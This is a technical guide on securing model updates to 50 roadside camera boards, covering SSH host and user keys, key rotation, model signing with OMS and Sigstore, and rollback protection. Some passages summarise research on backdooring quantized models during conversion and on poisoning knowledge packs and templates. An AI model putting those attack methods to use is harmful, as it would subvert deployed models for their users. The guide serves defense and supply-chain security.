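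The camera team could easily make the same mistake. OpenSSH creates host keys on first start if the machine has none. Suppose a developer sets up one board, starts it to test it, and copies its memory card 49 times. All 50 boards then have the first board's private key. Someone who steals one board from a roadside cabinet can impersonate any of the other 49, and the laptop will show no warning even with `StrictHostKeyChecking` set to `yes`, because the key matches the one stored for that board. Because the keys are identical, a wrong address could also send one junction's package to another without an error.

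User keys limit the damage from a stolen host key, because the impostor can't reuse the laptop's login signature. But the impostor can still collect the package and fake a successful update.

### Host keys in DNS

One way to avoid manual checks is to publish fingerprints in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. An SSHFP record holds a named machine's fingerprint, and OpenSSH looks it up if the user turns on `VerifyHostKeyDNS`. The lookup is only trustworthy with DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS answers. Without these signatures, an attacker on the network path can replace the fingerprint as well as the server.

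Few people use these records. Neef and Wisiol checked one million popular domain names and about 137 million names from public logs of web certificates, and found the records for about 1 in 10,000. In the larger group, 10,378 names had at least one fingerprint that matched the server, but only 3,896 of those had DNSSEC.

Hennig and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and two other universities, later studied German domains. Of the 3,267 names with SSHFP records where they could reach an SSH server, half (1,638) had an insecure configuration: 1,201 lacked DNSSEC and 437 had fingerprints that didn't match the server. They wrote to 518 domain owners about the problem, and 27% fixed it. Both studies covered only public names. Neef notes in APNIC's *Improving SSH's security with SSHFP DNS records* (2022) that organisations may also use the records on internal networks, where outsiders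 can't measure them.

Qualys (2025), a security company, found a flaw in `VerifyHostKeyDNS` that let an impostor make the client skip the host key check. The client treated only one error code as a failure. If it ran out of memory at the wrong point in the check, it produced a different code and connected as though the key were correct, without asking or warning the user. The flaw, CVE-2025-26465, dates from December 2014, and NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists OpenSSH versions 6.8p1 to 9.9p1 as affected.

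An attacker can exploit the flaw only if the client has `VerifyHostKeyDNS` turned on. The option is off by default, although FreeBSD had it on from September 2013 to March 2023. The attacker must also be on the network path and exhaust the client's memory during the host key check. Qualys demonstrated this on a client limited to 256 MB. The option is probably off on the laptop and the boards, but the team should check both. A board acts as the client when it sends pictures back over SSH, and it has less memory to exhaust. Updating OpenSSH removes the flaw.

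DNS records suit the boards poorly because many roadside devices have no public name. A team that does use DNS records should publish SHA-256 fingerprints, because the OpenSSH project plans to ignore the older SHA-1 fingerprints.

### Host keys for 50 boards

The best time for the team to set up host key validation is in the workshop, before it installs the boards. It should delete the host keys from the master image, so that each board generates its own at first boot. The developer then connects to each board directly by cable, so that no other machine can impersonate it, and records its name and public host key. A script can confirm that all 50 keys are different. If two are the same, either someone copied a card that had already been booted, or the boards don't have a good source of random numbers.

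The team can save the list on the laptop as a `known_hosts` file and set `StrictHostKeyChecking` to `yes`. The overnight script runs without prompts because every board is already on the list. The team should keep a second copy of the list somewhere else, since malware on the laptop could add an impostor's key to the file.

A list of host keys is manageable with one laptop and 50 boards. With several workstations, someone has to update every copy each time a board changes. Host certificates, which are signed statements that a host key belongs to a particular name, save that work. The team creates one key pair, the certification key, and uses it to sign each board's public host key. Each workstation then needs only the public half of the certification key. *Why aren't we using SSH for everything?* (Ts'o, 2015) describes using this method instead of checking fingerprints, with certificates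 that last 52 weeks.

IETF's *SSH Certificate Format* (2025), a draft standard, includes a field that marks a certificate as a host or user certificate and another that lists the names it covers. The team should put only one board's name in each certificate. OpenSSH's *release 10.3* (2026) supports wildcards in host certificates, so one certificate could cover every board, but a thief with one board could then pose as any of them.

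Anyone who steals the private certification key can create a valid identity for any board, so the key should be kept off the everyday laptop, for example on a hardware security key or the separate conversion machine. Certificates also expire, so boards that stay in the field for years need new ones before then. The developer can install these over SSH because the board's host key doesn't change.

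Reinstalled boards need a procedure of their own. When a technician replaces a failed memory card, the board generates a new host key, and the laptop shows the same warning that it would show for an impostor. If this happens often, developers learn to delete the old entry and reconnect, which turns every warning into another first use. The team could handle it like this:

1. The technician logs the replacement before anyone tries to connect to the board.
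2. The technician reads the new fingerprint from a screen or cable attached to the board and gives it to the developer by phone.
3. The developer fetches the new key, confirms that its fingerprint matches, and updates the list or issues a new certificate.
4. If the old card is missing, the developer adds its key to OpenSSH's `RevokedHostKeys` file, and the laptop will refuse that key from then on.

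If a board's host key has changed and the log records no replacement, that is a reason to stop the update and send someone to inspect the board. OpenSSH refuses every host if the revocation setting names a file it can't read.

OpenSSH has an easier method for a planned key change on a working board. After a successful login, the board can send its new key over the existing connection, and the laptop adds it to the user's `known_hosts` file. This doesn't work if the laptop verified the board using a system-wide list or a certificate.

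The rented training host needs the most attention because the team may rent a new server for each round of training. Each new server has a new host key, so each download begins with a first connection, and a user key protects downloads less than any other transfer. Many cloud providers show a server's startup log on their website, and the log often includes the host key's fingerprint, which the developer can paste into the SSH prompt. If the provider doesn't show the fingerprint, the developer can generate the host key on the laptop, install it through the provider's setup page when creating the server, and then delete the laptop's copy of the private key.

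## What does key-based access protect, and what does it leave open?

Host keys let the laptop check that it has reached the right board, and user keys let the board check who is logging in. User keys end password guessing, but anyone with a copy of the developer's private key can do whatever the developer's account can do.

### How a key replaces a password

The developer creates a key pair on the laptop and adds the public key to a file on each board called `authorized_keys`. Each account on a board has its own list. Ylonen and Lonvick describe the login that follows:

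1. The laptop sends the account name and the public key, and asks whether the board would accept that key.
2. The board looks for the key in the account's list and answers yes or no.
3. If the answer is yes, the laptop uses the private key to sign data that ties the login to this session and account.
4. The board checks the signature against the public key and opens the session.

With key-based login, the private key never leaves the laptop, and a signature recorded in one session can't be reused in another. With password login, malware on one board could collect the password and try it on the other 49. A thief who copies `authorized_keys` from a board gets only public keys.

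### How often attackers guess passwords

Most of the evidence comes from honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attacks. In *Getting to the root of SSH Compromises*, Munteanu (2025) analysed about 750 million SSH sessions at 221 honeypots between November 2021 and August 2024. Each honeypot received an average of roughly 3,400 sessions per day, although some received far more than others. The five most common passwords in successful root logins included the factory defaults of two TV boxes, so attackers were looking for small devices as well as servers.

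Two students at the SANS Technology Institute ran honeypots on Raspberry Pi boards in 2026. Jiminez (2026), in *22 Seconds to Compromise*, counted more than 72,000 login attempts in 30 days on a home internet connection. Nason (2026), in *The Behavior of Coordinated SSH Brute Force Attacks*, recorded 200 to 400 attempts a day in the first week, but more than 300,000 on 8 March. Nason links the peaks to the war in Iran and to security advisories, but this is hard to establish from one honeypot.

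Criminals also build password guessing into malware for edge devices. ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026) presents security company Fortinet's analysis of a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, that has been attacking internet-connected devices since July 2026. The botnet's malware includes an SSH password guesser and a tool that captures login details.

A long random password would also withstand this guessing. Even eight random lowercase letters have about 209 billion combinations, and trying them all at 300,000 a day would take about 1,900 years. The guessers succeed against default and common passwords. Keys remove the need to trust that every board has a strong password, and they stop an attacker from reusing a captured one.

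Adding a key doesn't turn off password login, so attackers can keep guessing passwords if the team leaves both methods on. In November 2026, a flaw called SSHole gave another reason to turn off password login. According to GreyNoise's *SSHole (CVE-2026-123158) Activity 2026* (2026), it let attackers log in with a password even to accounts set to refuse passwords. It affected OpenSSH on Linux systems built with musl, a compact system library, such as Alpine Linux. Exploit code was public about four hours after the fix, and GreyNoise saw the first possible attempt about four hours after that. *Hackers Exploiting 'SSHole' Authentication Bypass in OpenSSH* (Arghire, 2026) reported that botnets and cryptocurrency miners were using the flaw by 9 November. The team should update any affected boards and turn off password login for the whole server, not just for individual accounts.

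### Keys that attackers add

An attacker who gets into an account once can add a public key to its list of authorized keys, as the Ray attackers did, and changing the password doesn't remove that key. On Jiminez's honeypot, a script guessed the root password and, within 22 seconds, deleted the existing keys, added its own and changed the password.

The camera team would soon notice if they were locked out of a board. Munteanu describes a less noticeable version of the same attack that doesn't change the root password. If the attacker also left the developer's key in place, every login would work as before.

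*Catch-22* (Munteanu, Smaragdakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search the internet for these added keys. An SSH server indicates whether it would accept a public key before it requires a signature. The researchers could therefore send a server an attacker's public key and learn from the response whether that attacker could log in. They couldn't log in themselves because they didn't have the private keys.

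The security company Bitdefender gave the researchers 52 public keys from honeypots, malware and investigations of break-ins. Between April and July 2024, the researchers offered these keys to servers on the standard SSH port, 22, and a common alternative, 2222. They tried the account names `root`, `admin` and `udatabase`, which were used in 83% of the break-ins in Bitdefender's data. To avoid overloading servers, they made at most one attempt per address per hour. A full scan of one port took 37 days.

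Some servers accept every key. To identify them, the researchers first offered a "canary", a new key that nobody could have installed, and excluded the servers that accepted it, about 0.2% of the total.

On port 22, the test worked on about 16.9 million servers, while another 8.3 million returned errors or timed out. The researchers found malicious keys at 21,224 addresses, or about 1 in 800 of those tested. Port 2222 added 480 addresses, for a total of more than 21,700 in 144 countries. They found 41 of the 52 keys. The key from the campaign that Jiminez linked to the 22-second attack made up 72% of the finds on port 22. It also appeared 610 times on servers running Dropbear, a small SSH program common on embedded devices.

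The published total of 21,700 "systems" appears to count addresses, and one machine can have several. Counting by host key gives 16,753 servers on port 22. That figure may be too low, because separate devices sometimes share a host key.

Some of the finds were probably not break-ins. The code-hosting service gitee.com accepted a few of the keys, most likely because attackers had opened ordinary accounts there. The researchers also suspected that some machines with another key belonged to whoever controlled it. But one find was a core router at a large European internet provider, and the provider began an investigation.

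The study would also have missed many compromised machines, because it couldn't detect keys outside Bitdefender's set, keys on other accounts, or devices behind a firewall. The researchers passed their results to organisations that warn network operators. In *Catch-22*, a magazine article about the study, Munteanu, Fiebig and colleagues (2025) report a clear fall in the number of compromised machines afterwards.

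The camera team can check its own boards more directly by comparing every account's key list with a master copy. It should also create a new key to use only for the boards, because GitHub publishes its users' public keys and an outsider could use the same test to find boards that accept the developer's GitHub key.

### Limiting what a key can do

The team can't rule out the theft of a private key, as the LiteLLM attacks showed. When a thief logs in with a stolen key, the board's log records it as an ordinary login by the developer. The team can still make a stolen key much less useful.

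Letting the developer log in as root is the simplest setup and the most dangerous. The team can instead create a `deploy` account that has no administrator rights and can't write to the model directory. The developer uploads each package to a separate directory, and an installer running on the board under another account checks the package and moves it into place.

The `deploy` account's `authorized_keys` file could have this entry, with the key itself shortened:

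```
restrict,from="203.0.113.7",expiry-time="20270331",command="internal-sftp" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... deploy-2027-q1
```

| Part | Effect |
|---|---|
| `restrict` | Turns off extras such as agent forwarding, interactive terminals and tunnels to other machines |
| `from="203.0.113.7"` | Accepts the key only from this network address |
| `expiry-time="20270331"` | Stops accepting the key on 31 March 2027 |
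| `command="internal-sftp"` | Allows file transfer only, whatever command the client asks for |
| `ssh-ed25519 AAAA...` | The type of key and the public key |
| `deploy-2027-q1` | A label, so that the team can tell which key this is |

This entry doesn't limit where the files can go. The team can set that limit with `ChrootDirectory` in the SSH server's settings, which confines the account to one directory and its subdirectories. OpenSSH requires that root own this directory and that no one else can write to it, so the uploads go into a subdirectory.

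The team should also keep the key list in a directory that only root can write to. By default the list is in the account's home directory, where an intruder using the account might be able to add a key or delete the restrictions. Moving the list prevents this unless the intruder gains root access.

The address limit works best if the developer always connects through the same office network or VPN. It stops a thief who copies the key to another computer, but not malware running on the developer's laptop, because that malware connects from the permitted address.

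A short-lived user certificate limits how long a stolen key is useful. It works like a host certificate, but lets a particular key log in to named accounts until a set time. The boards store the public half of a certification key instead of the developer's own key, and accept any valid certificate signed with it. If the developer issues an eight-hour certificate for a release, a thief who copies it the next morning can't use it to log in. A certificate can also include a forced command and limit the addresses it can be used from. The certification key for user certificates needs the same protection as the one for host certificates.

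If a hardware security key requires a touch for each login, updating 50 boards takes 50 touches. The team can avoid this by using the hardware key to store the key that signs login certificates. One touch then signs an eight-hour certificate for the night's updates, and the update script logs in with an ordinary key and that certificate. Malware could still steal the script's key and certificate during those eight hours.

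The training host and the boards should accept different keys. This helps only if the team stores the private keys separately, because malware on the developer's laptop will take both if they are in the same folder. The key for the boards could stay on a hardware device that the developer plugs in only for releases.

The SSH standard also lets a server require further authentication after a valid signature. OpenSSH can require two different keys for one login. If two people each hold one, a thief needs both keys to upload a package.

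### Pushing models or letting the boards fetch them

So far the laptop has pushed packages to the boards. With an over-the-air update service, the boards fetch them from an update server instead, perhaps once an hour. This changes which machines hold private keys and what a thief can do with them.

| Stolen credential | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| Push: a key to a root account | Replace the model, the runtime and the key lists on all 50 boards |
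| Push: a restricted upload key | Send a package to the installer on all 50 boards |
| Fetch: one board's download key | Download the current package |
| Fetch: the key for publishing packages | Offer a package to all 50 boards |
| Fetch: an administrator login to the update server | Offer packages, change who may publish and delete the records |

Pushing requires every board to run an SSH server that the laptop can reach. If the boards have public addresses, attackers can reach them too. Boards that fetch their packages instead can refuse all incoming connections, so attackers have no login to guess. This would have blocked SSHole. Fetching also works on mobile networks that don't allow incoming connections. The team may still need a way in for repairs, such as a VPN or a cable.

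If boards fetch their own packages, each roadside cabinet contains a private key. Every board should have its own read-only key, so that after a theft the team can remove that board's key from the server without affecting the other 49. The thief would still have the package, including the model. A board that only receives pushed packages doesn't need a private user key. If it also uploads pictures, it has a key for that, which should give access only to the holding area for new pictures.

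With restricted accounts, an attacker who steals either the upload key used for pushing or the publishing key used for fetching can offer a bad package to the whole fleet, and SSH doesn't check what is in the package. Fetching is probably better for boards with public addresses, provided the team protects the update server at least as well as it would protect the laptop. For boards on a private network, restricted pushing is simpler and avoids running another server.

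### Replacing keys on 50 boards

For a planned key change, the team can add the new key to all 50 boards, test a login to each, and then remove the old key. Both keys work during testing, so a mistake doesn't lock anyone out. If someone may have stolen the old key, the team should remove it immediately, using a separate emergency key kept offline.

After a theft, the team should replace every account's key list with a fresh copy instead of deleting one line, because the thief may have added another. It should also close any open SSH sessions, since removing a key doesn't end them. If the thief had root access, the team needs to reinstall the board completely, because the thief could have hidden other ways in.

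Some boards will be offline. If the update reaches 47 of them, the other three will still accept the stolen key when they come back. The team needs a record of which boards have confirmed the change, and it should block SSH to the rest until they do. An expiry date in `authorized_keys` limits how long a key works, even on boards that nobody can reach, but it depends on the board's clock. A cheap board without a clock battery may start up with an old date and accept an expired key, so it should set its time from a trusted source before it allows logins.

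Certificates make routine changes easier, because the developer can get a new one without changing anything on the boards. To cancel a certificate before it expires, the team has to send every board a revocation list, and offline boards won't receive it. If the certificate lasts only eight hours, waiting for it to expire may be quicker. If someone steals the certification key, the team has to replace the matching public key on all 50 boards.

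When boards fetch their updates, the team can cancel a board's download key immediately, even if the board is offline, by removing the key from the update server. The publishing key is also in one place, so the team can replace it without visiting or contacting any board.

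## What do hashes and signatures add to a secure connection?

SSH protects a model only in transit, but a signature can protect it from when someone signs it until a board checks it, including while it is stored on disk.

Suppose the camera team downloads its trained weights on Monday, converts them on Tuesday and updates the boards on Thursday. On Wednesday, malware on the laptop alters the converted package. SSH then encrypts the altered package and delivers it without errors to all 50 boards. Both transfers are secure, every host key matches and the login is genuine. If the developer had signed the package on Tuesday with a key the malware couldn't use, each board could have detected the change and refused the package.

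*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. It recommends verifying the signature as late as possible, ideally just before the model is loaded from disk into memory. A signature can't help if the model was already bad when someone signed it, and changes made after the last signature check need other controls.

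### Why a hash beside the model proves little

Many download sites list a file's hash next to the file. Checking the hash catches a damaged download, but it does little against an attacker who has got into the server. The attacker can replace the package and swap the old hash for the new package's hash, so the check will still pass on a board that downloads both.

A hash helps against an attacker only if the board gets it from somewhere the attacker can't write to. The developer could send the hash by a separate route, but would have to do this for every release. With signatures, the team installs one public key on each board while it is in the workshop, and the board can then use that key to check every later package.

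Programmers often ask what a signature adds when the connection is encrypted and their lock file already contains each package's hash. In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) answers that the hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash. If the file was already malicious then, it will still match.

The board also has to reject packages that have no signature, because an attacker who controls the server can delete the signature file. If the board only warns about unsigned packages and installs them anyway, the check doesn't stop this attacker. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes signature checks for KServe, a platform that runs models on server clusters. In the design's strict mode, any problem blocks the model from starting, including a missing signature or a crash in the checking software. However,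 this lets an attacker stop a server from starting by damaging its model. A camera board can avoid most of this harm by continuing to run its old model when a new package fails the check.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

A model package has several files, and signing each one separately would let an attacker combine the weights from one release with the settings from another. The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) covers the whole package with one signature. Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer developed it with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its contents. CoSAI's paper explains the process, which for the camera team would go like this:

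1. The signing software hashes each file in the package: the model, `tail.onnx` and `metadata.yaml`.
2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list called a manifest, with a fixed layout so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about files, and signs it with the private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate file called a Sigstore bundle. The model files stay unchanged.

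To verify the package, the board first checks that the signature comes from a signer it trusts. It then hashes its own copy of each file and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. If any hash doesn't match, the board rejects the package.

The board should also reject any file that isn't in the manifest, since the runtime might load it. IBM tells users of its signed Granite models to make sure, before they run the check, that nobody has added, removed or modified files.

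Teams sometimes sign only the weights, because they expect to edit the other files later. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on language models through unsigned templates, the files that set how an application words its requests to the model. Signing the whole release stops the attack if the application checks the signature when the model runs, but signing only the weights doesn't. If the camera team signed only its weights, an attacker could still swap "cyclist" and "pedestrian" in `metadata.yaml`.

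### Signing with Sigstore

OMS works with several kinds of key. A team can use a plain key pair, a certificate from its own organisation, or Sigstore, a free service that avoids long-lived signing keys. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains how Sigstore works:

1. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as an email or GitHub account, and receives a login token.
2. The signing software creates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the public key to the developer's account for about ten minutes.
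3. The software signs the manifest and throws the private key away.
4. A timestamp, or an entry in Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records when this happened.

Someone who verifies the model a year later checks that the certificate names the expected account and that the signature was made within those ten minutes. The developer has no private key to store, so a thief can't later steal one from the laptop.

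The public log makes misuse easier to discover because a company can search it for signatures in its name that it didn't make. Google adds that the log prevents an attacker from secretly giving one user a different model from everyone else, because the signature on that model would be visible too. The log helps only if somebody checks it, and it doesn't stop a board from installing a malicious package in the meantime.

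Sigstore also makes a developer's login more valuable to a thief, who can sign as the developer until the stolen login token and certificate expire. A flaw that Chainguard reported on 22 November 2026 removed that time limit. Sigstore accepted a faulty public key for which one fixed signature is valid for every file. An attacker with one stolen token could get a certificate for that key and keep signing new files after the certificate expired. Sigstore's timestamp covers the signature, which was the same for every file, so one timestamp would presumably have worked for all of them. The maintainers released fixes the day the flaw was reported.

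### Checking signatures offline

Sigstore's usual method depends on public services, but a roadside board may have a poor connection or none. In Kliukovkin's design, disconnected sites use a fixed key or a private certificate instead. A fixed key is also simpler for the camera team, which copies the public key to each board before installation. The board needs nothing else to verify a package.

A plain public key has no name or expiry date attached. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes it as key material alone, without a certificate. The board's software therefore has to know what the key may sign and when to stop accepting it. Mistakes in that software can go unnoticed for a long time. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026), Sigstore's Go library didn't check whether a long-lived key had expired by the time of a signature. Someone who obtained an expired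 key could sign files that the library would accept. Version 1.2.1 fixes this.

### Who signs models in 2026

A few large publishers sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in NGC, its download catalogue, since March 2025. Users can verify them with NVIDIA's published certificate. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore with a company account, but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change.

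Google tried another approach on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and records the event in Sigstore's log. Publishers don't have to do anything new. But the signature only protects the model from the upload onwards, so if someone had already altered the file on the publisher's laptop, Kaggle would sign the altered version.

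In *Position*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that more publishers should sign their models because open models have serious supply-chain risks, some of which attackers have already exploited. For example, an attacker can replace a model with malware, or a publisher may train one on poisoned data or with vulnerable software. The researchers propose using Sigstore both to sign models and to prove facts about the training data. One of them, Mihai Maruseac, chairs the OpenSSF's model signing project, so the paper comes partly from people who build the tools it recommends.

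Kliukovkin notes that publishers now sign models but users still mostly have to check the signatures by hand. Red Hat sells a tool that checks them automatically on server clusters, but only for the applications it is configured to cover. Kliukovkin's own design for KServe was still under review in July 2026. The camera team has to build the check into its own installer.

A download site's signature may not prove that a release is genuine. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, explains that when a site signs uploaded packages with its own key, a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a real one. An attestation, a signed record of where a release came from, gives more information. In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, the software the camera team uses. The first versions came from the project's real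 release process, so they had valid attestations. A later batch, uploaded with a leaked token, had none, which helped investigators separate the two. A client that required attestations would have rejected the later batch but still installed the first.

### How to sign a converted model

The signature on the trained weights can't cover the package sent to the boards, because conversion changes the file. CoSAI recommends a new signature after every step that alters a model, including quantization.

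Signing the converted package shows who produced it, but not that it came from the right weights. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest converter can add a backdoor and sign the result just as validly as an honest one. They recommend that whoever converts a model sign a statement that links the output to everything that went into it. For the camera team, the statement could have these entries:

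| Entry | What it records | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Hash of the trained weights | Anyone who wants to trace the package to a training run |
| Calibration | Hash of each calibration image | Anyone who repeats the conversion |
| Tool | Converter version, a hash of the program, and its settings | Anyone who repeats the conversion |
| Machine | Processor type and operating system | Anyone who repeats the conversion and gets a different file |
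| Output | Hash of each file in the package | The board |
| Release | Package name, version number, expiry date and board type | The board |

A board can check only the last two entries, because it doesn't have the trained weights and couldn't run the converter anyway. To check the others, someone has to convert the same weights again on a clean machine and compare the output hashes. Without that second conversion, the only evidence that the output came from the input is the signer's statement, and a compromised conversion machine can sign a false statement as easily as a compromised training host can.

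Liu and Tsai tested how often outsiders could repeat the conversion of popular language models. They were able to assess 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, a format for running language models on ordinary computers. None recorded the publisher's conversion environment, such as the compiler and processor type, and only 19 of the descriptions gave the version of the conversion tool. The inputs were easier to find. For up to 148 repositories, an outsider could in principle get both the original weights and any calibration data.

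They then tried to recreate eight converted files from four repositories, and reproduced one using only what the publisher had disclosed. When they also supplied a compiler setting and the exact precision of each part of the model, they reproduced seven bit for bit on an x86 computer. The compiler setting controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds, which can slightly change the stored weights. Fixing this setting made no measurable difference to the quality of the model they tested.

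Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's calibration values from the same text the publisher had used, but none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. Using the new values changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. The publisher therefore has to supply the calibration file with its hash. The camera team should likewise keep its calibration images, not just a note of where they came from.

Liu and Tsai found that accepting small differences is unsafe when a repeated conversion can't match exactly. In a model with 1.1 billion quantized weights, their statistical tests couldn't distinguish about two million small random changes by an attacker from harmless rounding. A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. They made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly altering the stored values for one word, and the altered model passed every test.

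Liu and Tsai studied one conversion tool, llama.cpp, and mostly one family of language models. Nobody has published the same test for Rockchip's converter. The team can check whether that converter produces identical files by converting the same weights twice on one machine, then once on another. If the files differ, the team should find the cause before relying on the comparison.

A draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes recording hashes of the original weights, the conversion tool and the converted file. Liu and Tsai object that the draft doesn't require a record of the calibration data. They also note that a hash of the tool identifies the program but doesn't show how to build an equivalent one on another computer.

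### Update attacks on a Raspberry Pi 5

A valid signature shows that someone approved a package, but not that they still approve it or meant it for the device that received it. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested how much this matters on a Raspberry Pi 5 with no network access. They work for a company that develops software in this area, but they have released their code and data.

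The updates contained documents, not model weights. The device ran a language model that answered questions using a "knowledge pack", a set of 950 Wikipedia passages with a search index. Each pack had a signed manifest of file hashes.

One study compared two ways of checking a pack. The basic check accepted a signature from any key on the device's list and compared the file hashes. The layered check accepted only a signature from the key named in the manifest, and only if that key had not been revoked. It also required a higher version number than the installed pack's, an expiry date in the future, and compatibility with the software that searches the passages.

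| Pack offered to the device | Basic check | Layered check |
|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accepts | Accepts |
| Older pack (rollback) | Accepts | Rejects |
| Current version issued again | Accepts | Rejects |
| Expired pack | Accepts | Rejects |
| Pack for different search software | Accepts | Rejects |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accepts | Rejects |
| Pack signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | Accepts | Rejects |
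| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejects | Rejects |
| Pack with an altered passage | Rejects | Rejects |
| Pack with an index from another build | Rejects | Rejects |
| Validly signed pack with false content | Accepts | Accepts |

The basic check accepted six of the nine update attacks, while the layered check rejected all nine. The layered check took 4.55 milliseconds in the update tests, compared with 4.53 for the basic check. In the main experiment, verifying the signature and hashes took a median of 4.4 milliseconds. Preparing the passages' search data on the device took 28.8 minutes, so it makes sense to build a pack elsewhere and only verify it on the device.

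The first version of the layered check had a serious bug. It tested the signature against every key on the list, then checked whether the key named in the manifest was revoked. An attacker could sign with the revoked key, name the current one in the manifest, and pass both tests. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the bug during review, fixed it and repeated all the update tests. The camera team should test its installer against the same attack.

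The last pack in the table had a valid signature and a new version number, but false content. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose 30 questions that the device had answered correctly. For each one, they added five short passages that stated a wrong answer. The device then gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave another wrong answer to one. Further checks on whether the documents supported the answers stopped only one of the 14 planted answers, because the planted passages supported them.

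The results for signatures and version numbers should also apply to model packages, because those checks don't depend on what is in the files. The 4.4-millisecond figure won't apply to large models, which take longer to hash. The poisoning result doesn't cover weights, but the camera team has a similar problem. If an attacker adds a backdoor during training and the team signs the model, every board will accept it.

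The tests did not cover some of the conditions that the layered check depends on. For example, an attacker must not be able to reset the stored version number, and the device must protect the list of revoked keys. The signing key was also kept on the device for convenience, which would defeat the purpose of signing on a real roadside board.

### How update systems prevent rollback

Suppose version 11 of the camera team's model misses cyclists at dusk, and version 12 fixes this. An attacker who controls the update server can bring the fault back by offering version 11 again, because its signature is still valid. Kliukovkin notes that the attacker could also offer a different model signed by the same team, such as one for another kind of camera, and recommends checking the model's name and version as well as the signer.

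The IETF's manifest for updating small devices guards against rollback with a sequence number that only goes up. The device stores the number of the update it has installed and rejects any update with a lower one. The manifest can also include an expiry date.

The Update Framework (TUF), a widely used design for software updates, also protects against an attacker who hides new releases, known as a freeze attack. It divides the work among four signed files:

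- The root file lists the keys that may sign the other three.
- The targets file lists the available packages and their hashes.
- The snapshot file gives the current version of the targets file.
- The timestamp file identifies the newest snapshot and expires quickly, often within a day or so.

A device rejects any of these files if its version number is lower than the last one the device accepted. If an attacker blocks new releases and keeps sending the old files, the timestamp soon expires, which the device can detect. A version number alone can't reveal this attack, because version 11 still passes the check on a device that hasn't received version 12.

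TUF suits boards that fetch their own updates every hour. For boards that the laptop updates a few times a year, a version number and an expiry date in the signed statement are probably enough. A board should refuse to install an expired package but keep running the model it already has, or a long network failure would stop the traffic count. The team can detect withheld updates by having each board send its model version along with its counts.

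If version 12 turns out to be worse than version 11, the team can't send version 11 again. It has to sign the old files under a new number, 13. Replacing a memory card may reset the stored version number to zero, and the board would then accept any earlier package. The team can avoid this by setting the lowest acceptable version in the image it writes to new cards.

### The cost of hashing large models

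The camera team's 4.3 MB model takes a fraction of a second to hash. Large language models take much longer, and people are tempted to skip slow checks. *Sentry* reports 26 seconds to hash a model with 1.6 billion weights, while saving that model to disk takes 34 seconds.

Hashing is slow partly because each step of a common hash function needs the result of the one before. *Sentry* instead uses a Merkle tree. It splits the model into blocks, hashes each one separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. A GPU can process many blocks at once, which lets *Sentry* hash models up to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor, and datasets up to 180 times as fast. *Sentry* can also hash each layer separately, so someone who retrains only the last layers can show that the others haven't changed.

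*Sentry* signs on the GPU for speed, but to do so it copies the private key into the GPU's memory. On a rented training host, that puts the key on a machine that another company controls.

A server can avoid most of the hashing delay without a GPU by hashing a model file as it downloads. In Kliukovkin's tests with a 140 GB file, the download took about 37 minutes, and hashing during the download added less than 0.1%. Downloading first and hashing afterwards took 57 minutes, because the computer had to read the whole file back from disk. With a 14 GB file, this extra read added 7%.

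Hashing a model during the download doesn't detect changes made on the disk afterwards. CoSAI advises checking again just before loading, which can take a long time for a very large model. On the camera boards, both checks together would take too little time to notice.

### Where to keep the signing key

Anyone who can use the signing key can approve a package for all 50 boards, so where the key is kept matters more than the signature format.

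| Where the key is | What an attacker needs to sign a package |
|---|---|
| A file on the training host | Administrator access to a rented server |
| A file on the everyday laptop | One run of malware |
| A release pipeline that signs automatically | Control of the pipeline or of an account that can start it |
| A hardware key used on the conversion machine | Control of that machine while the key is plugged in, or the key itself and its PIN |
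| Two hardware keys, held by two people | Both of the above, or two people who approve a bad package |

Short-lived certificates limit the damage from a stolen key, but someone still has to control what gets signed. CoSAI prefers them because long-lived keys can leak, and gives the SolarWinds attack as an example. But in that attack, as in the October attack on LiteLLM, the company's own release process signed the malicious version, and it would have done so with a short-lived certificate too.

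A hardware key on the separate conversion machine is probably the best choice for the camera team. OMS can sign through PKCS#11, the standard interface to such devices, so the private key never has to be stored in a file. For each release, the developer plugs in the key, compares the package with a second conversion, signs the package, and locks the key away.

The training host can have its own key, less important than the release key. The host signs the weights as soon as training ends, and only the conversion machine accepts that signature. The boards accept only packages signed with the release key. An intruder on the training host could then sign bad weights, but couldn't use the host's key to sign a package that the boards would accept.

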